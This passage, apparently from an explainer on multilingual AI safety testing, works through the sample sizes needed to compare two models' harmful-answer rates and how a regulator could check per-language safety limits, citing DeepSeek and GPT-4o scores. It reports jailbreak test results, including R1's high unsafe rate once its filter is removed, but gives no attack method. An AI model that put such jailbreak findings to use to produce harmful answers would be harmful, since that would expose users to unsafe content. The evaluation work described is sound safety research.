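The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the rates are 2% and 4%, the numerator is 7.85 × 0.058 and the denominator is 0.0004, so each model needs about 1,140 prompts.

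| True rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 6% | 370 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

These numbers are for a single language. If the company in Kenya wants to compare two finalists in English and Swahili and detect a difference between 2% and 4%, it needs about 4,560 answers. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would reduce this to about 2,400 if their results had a correlation of 0.5.

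Many buyers cannot afford a test large enough to reliably detect the difference between 2% and 4%. With 300 prompts per model, the company would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. If the test found no significant gap, the company could still conclude that neither finalist is dramatically worse in Swahili, which may be all it needs to know. It could then treat the two as tied on safety and choose the one that refuses fewer harmless requests, or the cheaper one.

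The result applies only to the model, instructions and filter that were tested. A buyer that keeps its prompts and labels can rerun the test after each update to check for changes such as Gemini 3.8 Flash's multilingual deterioration.

### What a regulator needs to know

A regulator that sets a limit on the rate of harmful answers needs that rate measured in each language. Measuring it can take fewer prompts than comparing two products. If the limit is 5% and the true rate is 2%, testing roughly 250 to 300 prompts per language gives an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is under the limit.

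A minimum safety score should be checked in each language, because a model with a higher average can still fall below the minimum in some languages. DeepSeek called a language high-risk for a model if the model scored below 60% in it. Without DeepSeek's filter, V3 averaged 75.3% over the 50 languages and had one high-risk language, while R1 averaged 74.2% and had none. GPT-4o averaged 75.2% and had two. A rule that required at least 60% in every language would therefore have passed R1 and failed V3 and GPT-4o, although both had higher averages. But with 187 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so V3 may have failed by chance.

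The regulator also has to decide what to test. If users can reach a model only through the company's service, the relevant thing to test is the whole system, including the filter, as long as the company can't remove the filter afterward without telling anyone. If anyone can download the model, they can run it without the filter, so R1's unsafe rate of 85.9% under jailbreak is more relevant than the 4.3% with DeepSeek's filter.

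Current disclosures would not let a regulator apply a limit in each language. Anthropic's test covers seven languages, but only two of them, English and French, are among the European Union's 24 official languages, so it has no result for Polish, for example. Asking developers for the rate for each language behind their pooled figures would be an easy first step, since they must already have the labels for the languages they test, but Polish would require new tests.
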